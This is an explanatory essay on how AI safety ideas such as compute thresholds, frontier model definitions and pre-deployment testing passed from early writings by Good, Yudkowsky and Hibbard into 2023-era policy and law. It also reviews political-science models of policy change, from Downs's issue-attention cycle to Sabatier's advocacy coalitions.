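# How AI Safety Ideas Became Law: Compute Thresholds, Frontier Model Definitions and Testing Before Release

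## What are these ideas, and how did they reach governments by 2023?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. One branch deals with catastrophes in which someone uses a very capable AI system to kill on a large scale, or people lose control of the system itself. Until about 2022, a small community of researchers and writers did most of the work in this branch, and few officials took an interest. Since then, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have written ideas from it into binding law. A US executive order that was in force for a little over a year also included some of them. Four ideas recur in most of these texts.

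A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, usually enormous, that a developer runs over a body of data to make an AI model. It is measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Developers know roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, which is much of the threshold's appeal to lawmakers.

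A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The term lets lawmakers put duties on only a few large developers. Each law defines it differently, often with a compute threshold.

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. The developer, an outside evaluator or a government may do the testing. Testers often check whether the model would give real help to someone who wanted to make a biological weapon.

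A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Several companies wrote such policies before any law required one.

### From essay to enforcement

Ideas like these usually start in an essay whose author argues that a danger exists. Other authors then write a technical report that turns the argument into definitions, numbers and a test procedure that an official could use. Companies may adopt the practice as a voluntary commitment, which they can drop without penalty. In July 2023, for instance, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release.

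An executive order is the next step up. A US president can sign one without a vote in Congress, but it rests on powers that Congress has already granted, and the next president can cancel it. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. A statute is a step above an executive order, and lasts until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. An EU regulation is at the same level as a statute, since it applies directly in every member state. The highest step is enforcement, when a regulator or prosecutor investigates or fines a company.

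People confuse these steps because they use the same words for all of them. Headlines use "test" both for a company that promises in a press release to test its models and for one that must test them or pay a fine. A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a penalty or other enforcement, and most of what governments announced in 2023 was not binding.

### A small community and its texts

The oldest of these texts is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The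 first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The field of AI safety later grew out of that condition. Much of the paper is about how brains store meaning, and it makes no proposals for governments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, took up the problem around 2000, when he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) expected humanity's destiny to fall "into the hands of a self-modifying AI", and set out how programmers might make that AI benevolent. The safeguards he described are built into the AI itself. For example, if the system makes more than 50,000 improvements to itself while no programmer is watching,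 it loses its motive to grow further and calls the programmers, and at 51,000 it freezes until they arrive. The text left little for the state to do. Yudkowsky wrote that he would expect any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable", and that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem.

The quotation about Congress survives in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), which attacks it. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued on 9 May 2003 that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AI systems and give them their own values, profit for corporations and power for governments. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force through regulation, and an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. Yudkowsky replied on a mailing list by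 challenging him to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds of a safe outcome. He said this challenge had defeated every proponent of AI regulation so far.

Three days later, Hibbard (2003) replied with a draft rule covering every learning machine that ran at N operations per second or more. Training could at first reward such a machine only for making people happy. Hibbard guessed N at 10^15, wanting it high enough to exclude ordinary uses such as weather prediction but low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a person. Harmless learning systems above the limit could get exemptions, subject to inspection. He sketched a strict form of enforcement, in which only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines, and a looser one that would license private projects if they accepted inspectors inside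 their design teams. The designers would carry the burden of proof.

Hibbard also saw that regulators could work through chip manufacturers. Chips are everywhere, but few factories make them, so manufacturers could build a lock into every powerful chip that would stop it from working in a large cluster without an inspection certificate. He listed ways the scheme might fail. For example, an AI project might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second, far below his threshold, N. Critics of compute thresholds still make a version of this objection, arguing that better algorithms get more out of the same computation. Hibbard's N measures hardware speed, while the compute thresholds in today's statutes count the total operations used to train a model.

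In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press), Yudkowsky (2008) gave legislation a small role. He imagined a favourable world where most AI researchers do not want to build dangerous machines and the few who do cannot cause worldwide damage. A law there could require researchers to report their safety strategies publicly, or penalise those whose systems caused harm. Such reports would be close to today's published safety frameworks, but Yudkowsky mentioned them only as a passing example.

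Other writers of those years made proposals for government, most of them short. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) collected them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner suggested a federal board that could forbid research projects with an undue risk to human survival. Roman Yampolskiy and a co-author wanted review boards for AGI research like those that vet medical experiments on people. Grant Wilson drafted the most detailed scheme, a treaty under which an expert body would decide when a line of research had become worrying and states would then have to regulate or temporarily ban it. By contrast, the law professor John McGinnis argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that government should fund research into friendly AI rather than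 regulate. *Regulation and AI Risk*, a page on the wiki of LessWrong, the community's main discussion site, describes the writers who favoured regulation as "vague on the details", which seems fair except for Wilson and Hibbard.

Sotala and Yampolskiy broadly favoured regulation because they thought an arms race would be worse. They did not expect regulation soon, because mainstream academic opinion did not regard AGI as a serious threat. They also cited a prediction by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a co-author that regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", a technical achievement that would make the possibility of AGI clear to the public and policymakers.

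### Organisations and meetings

By then the community had institutions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others started the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up an AI governance programme inside Bostrom's institute. The programme became an independent organisation, GovAI, in 2021. Many of the people involved also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. A small number of wealthy donors, many from the technology industry, paid for much of the work.

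In 2010, MIRI, then under a different name, listed research, education and conferences among its methods, but not lobbying (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) carried the argument to a wider public. Its best-known claim is the orthogonality thesis, which Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, summarise as the view that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. A machine would therefore not drop a foolish aim just because it became very capable. Bostrom's policy advice was strategic and general. He recommended speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones and having rival projects cooperate. In 2016 he began a paper on policy with Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) derived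 a set of considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy. Neither text contained a draft rule that a government could adopt.

Two meetings organised by the Future of Life Institute brought these ideas to more people. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, calls the first, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, a landmark. It produced a research agenda and an open letter for safe and beneficial AI, which over 8,000 people eventually signed. The second, in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to set rules for genetic engineering, led to the Asilomar AI Principles. Several thousand AI researchers signed them, and more than a dozen other groups then issued principles of their own. The Asilomar text mentions catastrophic risk and avoiding a race that cuts corners on safety, but it sets no numerical limits, tests or penalties. In August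 2018 California's legislature endorsed the principles in a resolution without legal force, seven years before the state passed one of the main frontier AI statutes.

### How officials and critics received the concern

In 2016 the Obama administration held workshops on AI and asked for public comments, receiving 161. These comments are the best record of the state of the subject at that date. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces their passages on safety and long-term risk.

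Several respondents openly dismissed the worry. Stephen Smith, answering for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom's book described it, and that people outside the field had spread the idea through the media. Sven Koenig, answering for the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, complained about celebrities who were not experts. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in science fiction and high-school debate clubs. The US Chamber of Commerce's respondent attributed the fear of rogue AI to a misunderstanding of the technology. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the philosopher Daniel Dennett had already called concern about AGI an "imprudent pastime" because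 it draws attention away from nearer threats.

The organisations that did worry asked for very little. Bostrom, for the Future of Humanity Institute, suggested four research topics, including how to supervise a system when feedback on its behaviour is sparse and how to build one that does not resist interruption. The Future of Life Institute wanted more research funding. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote, "we recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space," citing the uncertainty among experts and the good that AI research could do. The sceptics at the scientific society asked for more than these organisations did. They wanted government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in settings such as financial trading, so that people could still oversee them.

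Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, cited Good's essay in a submission to the White House. He recalled that Good had once tried to estimate the value of an ultraintelligent machine. Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the British economy, and supposed that the machine might be worth a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might instead cause a loss of that size.

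The US government gave its official answer on 12 October 2016, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council, which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch, described the intelligence explosion accurately and judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified, dealing with present security, privacy and safety problems and funding research on longer-term ones.

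That reasoning works for research grants but not for a compute threshold, because there is little point in placing a special duty on the very largest models unless they carry dangers that smaller ones lack. A government has to give up the 2016 premise to adopt such a rule.

The press took the report as reassurance. The headline of Mlot's (2016) PCMag story was "White House: We're researching AI, but don't worry about killer robots". President Obama said in a *Wired* interview that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away", though he saw some prudence in benchmarks that would show it was approaching. MIRI called the report very promising and its recommendations on AGI reasonable. Hibbard disagreed again in his reply, *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, and asked for transparency about the purpose and means of all advanced systems.

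Two years later, in a May 2018 survey, Everitt and colleagues gave three pages to policy and wrote, "It could be said that public policy on AGI does not exist." Governments seldom separated AGI policy from general AI policy, which consisted mostly of grants, tax concessions and initial consultations on ethics. The European Commission had not yet produced an overall framework. They noted that the Trump administration had dropped the Obama administration's effort and turned mainly to military spending on AI and cybersecurity.

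The experts were also divided. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, described a "fuzzy split" between people who worked on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people who worked on the long term. They feared that a public quarrel would lead officials to treat both camps as interest groups, just as outsiders were losing the chance to frame the subject. The same year, the European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act, which sorted AI systems by use and set strict rules for areas such as hiring and policing. It contained nothing specific to large general-purpose models.

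### 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users, many of whom had never knowingly used such a system. Its release is the strongest candidate for Goertzel's Sputnik. In May 2023, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman noted that the threat of uncontrollable AI "became more widely discussed" with the spread of such models (Chesterman 2023).

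On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Elon Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but the laboratories did not pause. In a less famous passage, the signers also asked for new regulators, outside audits, and the tracking of highly capable systems and "large pools of computational capability". These requests were much closer to later law than the pause was. The signers did not say how to measure "more powerful than GPT-4", which a rule would have had to specify.

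On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained none of the four ideas, and it was short enough that people who would never have agreed on a moratorium could sign it. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, who had left Google that month.

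Officials had begun to act before that. In April the US Commerce Department asked for public comments on how to hold AI systems to account. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies at the White House. On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate panel that government license the most powerful models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the leaders of three of the same companies in London on 24 May, and the statement after the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. In June his government announced the summit held at Bletchley Park in November.

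In its amendments to the AI Act, the European Parliament added duties for what it called foundation models. In Congress, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, proposed a framework, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed another, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*. The seven companies made their promises to the White House in July, and Biden issued his order in October. Of these measures, only the order was binding by the end of the year.

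By November 2023, the literature also included concrete proposals to regulate advanced AI. *Advanced AI governance*, a review from that month, has a category for them, including proposals that rely on powers governments already hold. Five years earlier, Everitt and colleagues had found almost no such proposals.

### What counts as evidence of influence

Twenty years before Biden's order, Hibbard proposed a rule, with licences and inspectors, that applied above a set amount of computing power. But officials had their own precedent in the US export rules of the 1990s, which restricted the sale of computers above a set number of operations per second. Anyone who needs a measurable sign of a powerful machine may well choose computing power independently. An earlier, similar proposal is therefore weak evidence that a lawmaker borrowed the idea.

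Reused wording is stronger evidence of influence, especially when the shared detail is arbitrary. Two people may both think of a size limit, but they are less likely to independently pick the same number, exemption and odd phrase. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's sentence aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament and said she was quoting it. This shows that the statement reached the top of the Commission, but not that it shaped the AI Act, which the Commission had drafted two years earlier.

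Shared authorship is another kind of evidence. When someone who wrote a technical report also drafts a bill, or works in the office that does, the report's ideas could at least have reached the bill through that person. Charlotte Stix coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI while she was writing the 2021 paper with Maas. The paper discloses this and states that she used nothing confidential. Her position shows that someone from the community had access, but only the expert group's documents or members could show what, if anything, it took from her.

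Testimony can provide evidence of influence, but it has to be read with the speaker's motives in mind. Advocates like to claim credit, officials like to appear independent, and opponents may exaggerate an influence to discredit a law. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that campaigns against regulation, credited effective altruists and their allies with a key role in bringing existential risk to public attention, and took the new activity in Washington as a sign that their efforts were working. The first claim is some evidence of influence, though it comes from an opponent. The second is inferred from the order of events, and the inference fails because the open letters and the official meetings both came after ChatGPT's release. Senators might have written frameworks in 2023 even if nobody had published a letter.

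To separate the two causes, we need to look in the official texts for things that a popular chatbot would not have prompted by itself, such as talk of extinction or a reporting duty tied to training compute. Complaints about plagiarism or false answers don't help distinguish the two causes.

Dates are most useful for ruling out sources. The London statement of 24 May mentioned existential threats six days before the Center for AI Safety published its sentence, so the published sentence cannot have been the source, though the March letter could have been. Neither the letter nor the sentence could have influenced the Commission's 2021 draft.

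Hindsight can also make early proposals look more influential than they were. So many are on record that someone who starts from a finished law and searches backwards will nearly always find a forerunner. Judging their influence therefore means counting the proposals that failed too. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, for example, includes proposals for a treaty, review boards, worldwide surveillance and an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over humanity, and no government has adopted any of them to control AI.

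## What do models of policy change predict about an idea's path to law?

Most proposals for government action never become law. Scholars have built general models of how some do, covering who takes them up, in what order, after what kind of event, and what happens to them once the public loses interest. Such models are easy to fit to a law after the fact, since almost any law's history contains an alarming event, a persistent advocate and a sympathetic politician. A model is more useful when we can state in advance which dates, actors or events would prove it wrong.

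### Attention that rises and fades

The American economist Anthony Downs published *Up and Down with Ecology* in 1972, soon after public interest in pollution surged. He argued that interest in a domestic problem goes through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" that has little to do with how bad the problem is.

In the pre-problem stage, the harm already exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public takes little notice. Downs thought conditions were usually worse at this point than when people finally became interested. The stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm often follows dramatic events, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967. People become frightened but are confident that society can solve the problem quickly. They then gradually realise that significant progress would take money and sacrifices from large groups, because part of the harm comes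 from arrangements that benefit millions of people. Cars, for instance, cause smog and traffic jams, but drivers like being able to travel. Interest gradually declines as some people get discouraged, others avoid a threatening subject and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually causing alarm. In the post-problem stage, the old issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

The last stage differs from the first because governments have usually created new programs or agencies in the meantime. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up for its War on Poverty. The office was still running when he wrote, although public interest in poverty had faded.

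Downs did not expect every problem to go through the cycle. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes the conditions from his essay. The problem must hurt a minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population. It must come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. It must also have no exciting qualities of its own, or have lost them, so that public interest drops when television stops showing riots.

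If Downs is right, interest should fall only after people begin to see what they would have to give up for a solution. If interest collapsed while most people still expected to give up little, that would be evidence against him. The agencies and programmes that governments create at the height of the alarm should also survive after the alarm fades.

Downs based the cycle on his own impressions, without measurements. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for it in the structure of the US federal government. They used the official government manual to record each time the government created, replaced or abolished one of its organisations between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted the resulting 2,071 events by policy area and decade. They preferred organisations to budgets because a budget can grow without any political interest, for example when more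 people qualify for a benefit.

Almost every policy area had a peak decade, which accounted for 67 per cent of all changes for the environment but only 29 per cent for natural resources. A peak alone is weak evidence of a cycle, because one of five decades will almost always have the most changes. The decades also differed in length. The 1930s covered less than seven years of data, while the 1970s ran to the middle of 1982. Natural resources peaked in the 1970s with 32 changes, against 28 in the 1930s, but had more changes per year in the 1930s.

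After a peak, governments mostly replaced the new organisations with others doing similar work. In commerce, such replacements made up 38 per cent of changes in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. According to Peters and Hogwood, this was sometimes because the problem had gone away, as after a war, or because political priorities had changed. Governments that did a great deal in a short time also had to correct their mistakes. Downs had expected activity to be higher after a peak than before it, and in the areas that allowed a comparison it was on average 66 per cent higher. The gain in transport was small, however, with about 20 changes in each period before the 1960s peak and 22 in the longer period after it.

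To compare these changes with public opinion, Peters and Hogwood used 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Organisational activity and public concern peaked in the same decade in seven of twelve policy areas. Activity peaked a decade later in four areas and earlier in welfare. The link was looser when they counted only new organisations, with government moving before the public in three areas. Data grouped by decade are too coarse to test Downs's order of stages, because he described public interest as short-lived. They also cannot show whether people discover the cost before a law passes or only when officials try to carry it out, which Downs left unclear.

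Some problems hold attention for longer than the cycle predicts. Thingfinder notes that Americans name the economy as a concern in Gallup's polls year after year, while most other concerns come and go. In *AIDS in the 1980s*, Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) asked how a problem could stay important in the mass media for years. They observed that most theories described only the first burst of coverage.

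### From the fringe to the statute book

Downs wrote little about where an issue comes from before the public discovers it. Graham Molitor, director of government relations at the food company General Mills, concentrated on that period. Such a company has an interest in knowing which regulations are coming. In February 1976 he told a Senate panel that the country needed a "better and more scientific understanding of public policy issues genesis and development" (U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works, *Choosing Our Environment*, 1976). In his written statement, he complained that society waits for a confrontation to bring issues into focus and then responds in haste. In *The hatching of public opinion*, Molitor (1977) called muddling through too erratic, too costly and too dangerous a way to make policy.

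Molitor's answer was to watch for early signs. Hines (2021) credits him with finding that policy issues tend to follow an S-shaped life cycle, and describes a plan to use the curve to check whether emerging issues are maturing into current ones. At the bottom of the curve, only a few people, often marginal ones, write about an issue, and established experts tend to laugh at it or dismiss it. On the steep part, the issue becomes a trend. Specialists collect data on it, and it appears in technical journals, think-tank papers and the newsletters of interest groups. Near the top, newspapers and television cover it, the public forms opinions about it, and officials with staff and budgets work on it. Legislation comes at this late point. After the plateau, the issue may decline, die or start a new curve. Molitor also held that a few jurisdictions tend to legislate early and that others follow them.

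Molitor's order is easy to check against dates. Specialist texts should appear first, then mass coverage, then legislation. A statute passed while only specialists were discussing its subject would contradict this order, and so would one on a subject that no specialist had yet studied.

The S-curve is less useful for predicting which issues will climb it. Teachers of the method justify it by pointing out that every current problem was once an emerging issue, but this leaves out the issues that stayed on the fringe. Some practitioners also argue that when an issue seems to come from nowhere, the people scanning for it were inattentive, so a sudden appearance can never count as evidence against the curve.

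### Problems, proposals and politics

John Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, doubted that policy moves through orderly stages. He based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on interviews he held in the late 1970s with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport in Washington. He built on the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who in 1972 described organisations as "collections of choices looking for problems". In their model, solutions often exist before anyone has a problem for them to solve.

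Kingdon described three streams that run at the same time and mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem government should fix. A change in a statistic, the failure of an existing programme, or a focusing event such as a crash or an epidemic may draw their attention to it. In the policy stream, specialists circulate, criticise and combine proposals. The proposals that survive are technically workable, fit the specialists' values and do not cost too much. The politics stream includes elections, changes of officials, interest group campaigns and swings in the national mood.

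The three streams can be joined during short periods that Kingdon called policy windows. A window usually opens because of a change in the problem or politics stream, such as a disaster or a new administration. Policy entrepreneurs, who have often promoted the same proposal for years, then present it as a solution to a current problem to politicians who want something to act on. Maricopa's *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, an open textbook, calls an issue "ripe" once the context aligns and policymakers support the idea. If the entrepreneurs are slow, the window closes and they must wait for another.

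Kingdon's model most clearly predicts that specialists will have discussed the main content of a new law before the event that opened the way for it. If drafters invented that content after the event, Kingdon is wrong about that law. The model also leads us to expect action in short periods, each starting with an identifiable event or a change in politics.

Researchers have been revising this model for four decades, and Signé (2026) reviews their work in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Kingdon was mainly interested in how issues get onto the agenda, and many of the revisions concern what happens afterward. In 2015, Nicole Herweg and colleagues divided his window into two. In the agenda window, entrepreneurs join a problem to a policy and produce a proposal. In the later decision window, political actors have to get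 the proposal through the institutions, where vetoes, party numbers and bargaining matter. Camilla Bakken Øvald revised this in 2024, arguing that the agenda window often produces only a vague commitment, whose content may still change during the bargaining. An issue can therefore have high salience and many sponsors and still fail.

Signé reports Thomas Birkland's 1998 finding that disasters and other focusing events do not automatically open policy windows, which makes them less reliable triggers than a quick reading of Kingdon suggests. Much depends on whether the public already cares about the field, the causes and harms are clear, and organised groups are ready to use the event.

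Critics also argue that the streams are too flexible to predict outcomes because they can describe any case. Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis responded in 2016 with five propositions that researchers can test. For example, a proposal should do better when it is technically feasible and affordable, when the governing party is associated with the issue and when organised opposition is limited. Researchers can check these conditions before a vote, although they may disagree about what counts as limited opposition.

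The model was based on Washington and needs changes to work elsewhere. In a parliamentary system, the same party usually controls both the executive and the legislature, so Zahariadis proposed looking at the ideology of the governing parties. In work on the European Union, Robert Ackrill and Adrian Kay pointed out that unclear jurisdiction lets advocates choose among institutions. They also described spillovers, in which a policy change in one area forces a decision in a connected area that would not otherwise have happened.

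### Long stability and sudden change

Kingdon explained how an issue gets onto the agenda. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain this together with why many policies hardly change for decades. They called their account punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability interrupted by short bursts of change.

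Stability comes from a policy monopoly, in which a small set of officials, companies and experts controls the decisions and shares a way of describing the issue that makes their control seem natural. If the public thinks of nuclear power as a technical route to cheap electricity, it will leave the subject to engineers and a specialist agency. Small problems lead to small adjustments. Outsiders who want larger changes have to alter how the public sees the issue, for instance by describing nuclear power as a danger to nearby towns, or take it to a different venue, such as a court, a state government or another congressional committee. Baumgartner and Jones called the second tactic venue shopping. The two tactics support each other, because a new image attracts new participants, who demand hearings in new places. Once enough of them arrive, the monopoly can collapse quickly.

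Limited attention explains why the change is sudden. As *Essays on Policy Dynamics* puts it, "attention spans are limited in governments just as they are in people". A legislature can deal with only a few subjects at once and leaves the rest to specialised agencies, which mostly continue what they did the year before. When a subject reaches the top of the legislature's agenda, years of unaddressed pressure may produce a large change. A new monopoly often follows, with new institutions that shape the policy long after the public stops paying attention.

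Baumgartner and Jones expect new participants and a new image of the issue to appear before a major change, and the change itself to be large and concentrated in time. Steady growth through many small steps under the same agencies would contradict their theory, as would a major law that passed while the issue's image and participants stayed the same.

A case from American farming shows how much can happen without the burst. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) analyses how the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* covered genetically modified plants from 1978 to 2004. In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected that StarLink, a modified corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed, had entered human food. His coalition sent taco shells to a laboratory, which confirmed the contamination, and Bohlen then searched a newspaper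 database for a receptive reporter. The *Post* ran the story on 18 September. Four days later Kraft recalled its taco shells, and other companies recalled millions of boxes of similar products. StarLink's developer, Aventis, lost an estimated $100 million. In December, reporters revealed that the Environmental Protection Agency had known of the contamination as early as 1997.

This was a vivid event, with an organised group behind it and apparent proof that a regulator had failed. Coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record, yet polls showed little public concern and regulators made at most small changes. Nisbet and Huge point to the timing, since the disputed 2000 presidential election filled the news, and to who covered the story. Editors left it largely to business and science reporters, who wrote about industry and regulation, and political reporters never turned it into a scandal.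 The decisions stayed with agencies where scientists and industry had the most influence, so the policy monopoly held.

Nisbet and Huge proposed a model that combines Downs's cycle with the venue of the decision, lobbying of the media, journalists' storytelling habits and competition from other issues. They took the last element partly from the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, who argued in 1988 that a newspaper or a legislature can carry only a limited number of problems at once. A record level of attention to one issue may therefore still be low compared with other issues. Nisbet and Huge's evidence covers one technology in two newspapers, and the StarLink case cannot show whether a quieter autumn would have led to a new law.

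Michael Howlett, a Canadian political scientist, tested Downs's model and that of Baumgartner and Jones outside the United States. In *Issue-Attention and Punctuated Equilibria Models Reconsidered* (1997), he followed nuclear energy and acid rain on the public and government agendas in Canada from 1977 to 1992. He used time-series methods, including one that detects regular cycles, and found little support for either model. Stuart Soroka criticized the data, the statistics and Howlett's reading of the theories in the same journal in 1999, and Howlett (1999) replied in the same issue. Whoever was right, a search for regular cycles could miss the single rise and fall with irregular revivals that Downs described, and sixteen years is a short time to observe decades of stability.

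Howlett's result still gives reason for caution about applying American models elsewhere. Green-Pedersen and Wolfe (2010) observe that the idea of venue shopping reflects the theory's origin in the United States, though researchers have since applied it to several other countries. American advocates can go from Congress to an agency, a court or a state capital. In a country with fewer separate centres of power, a policy monopoly may be harder to break or may break differently.

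### Norms that spread between states

The models so far concern decisions within one political system. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the international relations scholars Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out a life cycle of norms, a model of how a standard of proper behaviour spreads from one country to many.

A norm emerges when norm entrepreneurs, people with strong convictions about how states ought to behave, persuade a first group of governments to accept it. The entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, which may be a charity or an international body. When enough states have accepted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which other governments join even without much pressure at home. They do so because they want to be seen as legitimate, to conform with their peers and to think well of themselves. Finally, states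 internalise the norm, so that lawyers, other professionals and civil servants follow it by habit and nobody argues about it any longer.

Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. Their example was the ban on anti-personnel land mines, which about 60 states supported by May 1997 and more than 120 signed that December. Which states join also matters. They called a state critical if the goal would suffer without it, and counted France and Britain as likely examples because both produced land mines. The one-third threshold is a pattern from earlier cases, with no theory to explain why it should be a third rather than a quarter.

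Finnemore and Sikkink noted that many emerging norms never reach the tipping point, so their model is easier to contradict with evidence of why states adopted a norm than with evidence that the norm failed to spread. The model predicts that early adopters act because domestic advocates persuaded them, and late adopters because other states had already acted. If late adopters joined mainly because of campaigns at home, several countries reached the same view without a cascade. Similar laws in two or three jurisdictions are not evidence of a cascade either, since a cascade needs a large group of followers.

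### Coalitions that last a decade

Paul Sabatier, an American political scientist, thought that others paid too much attention to the moment of decision. In a 1988 article, and then in *Policy Change and Learning* (1993), which he edited with Hank Jenkins-Smith, he argued that to understand how policy changes, one has to follow a policy area for a decade or more. He called the people who regularly take part in that area a subsystem. They include legislators, officials, lobbyists, journalists and researchers, who form a few advocacy coalitions based on shared beliefs.

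These beliefs have three layers. The deepest layer contains general values, such as the relative importance of liberty and security, which people almost never change. The middle layer contains policy core beliefs about the field itself, such as how serious a problem is and whether government or the market should handle it. The outer layer contains secondary beliefs about details, such as the right level for a standard or the design of a permit. Members of a coalition coordinate because they share the policy core, and they give up details before the core. Evidence can change minds on details, especially when both sides meet in a professional forum where they have to answer each other's technical arguments. Sabatier called this policy-oriented learning.

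Learning alone rarely changes the core of a government programme. Changing it usually takes a shock from outside the subsystem, such as an economic crisis, a change of government or a decision in another field, which gives a rival coalition more power. Policy brokers, who care more about limiting conflict than about either side's goals, look for compromises.

Sabatier predicts that in a dispute over core beliefs, allies and opponents will stay much the same for about ten years, so frequent changes of side by major participants would contradict his account. He also expects compromises to alter numbers and procedures but leave each side's main aims in place. He would find it hard to explain a coalition that accepted a change to its central aim without any outside shock.

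### Predictions that a record could contradict

| Model | Prediction | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Downs | Interest falls after people realise what a solution would cost them. | Interest collapses while most people still think the solution cheap, or stays high for many years. |
| Downs | Institutions from the period of alarm survive the loss of interest. | Governments abolish them without replacement once attention fades. |
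| Molitor | Fringe writing comes first, then specialist work, mass coverage and legislation. | A legislature acts before specialists have studied the subject or before the mass media cover it. |
| Molitor | A few jurisdictions legislate early, and others follow them. | Many jurisdictions act at once, or later ones ignore the early laws. |
| Kingdon | The content of a law is older than the event that opened the window. | Drafters invent the content after the event. |
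| Kingdon | Action comes in short periods that start with a visible event or a change in politics. | Laws pass at a steady rate with no such trigger. |
| Baumgartner and Jones | New participants, venues and images of the issue come before a major change. | A major change passes with the old participants and image intact. |
| Baumgartner and Jones | Change is large and concentrated, with long stability on either side. | Policy grows through many small, regular steps. |
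| Finnemore and Sikkink | A cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted a norm. | Most states adopt it quickly after only a handful have done so. |
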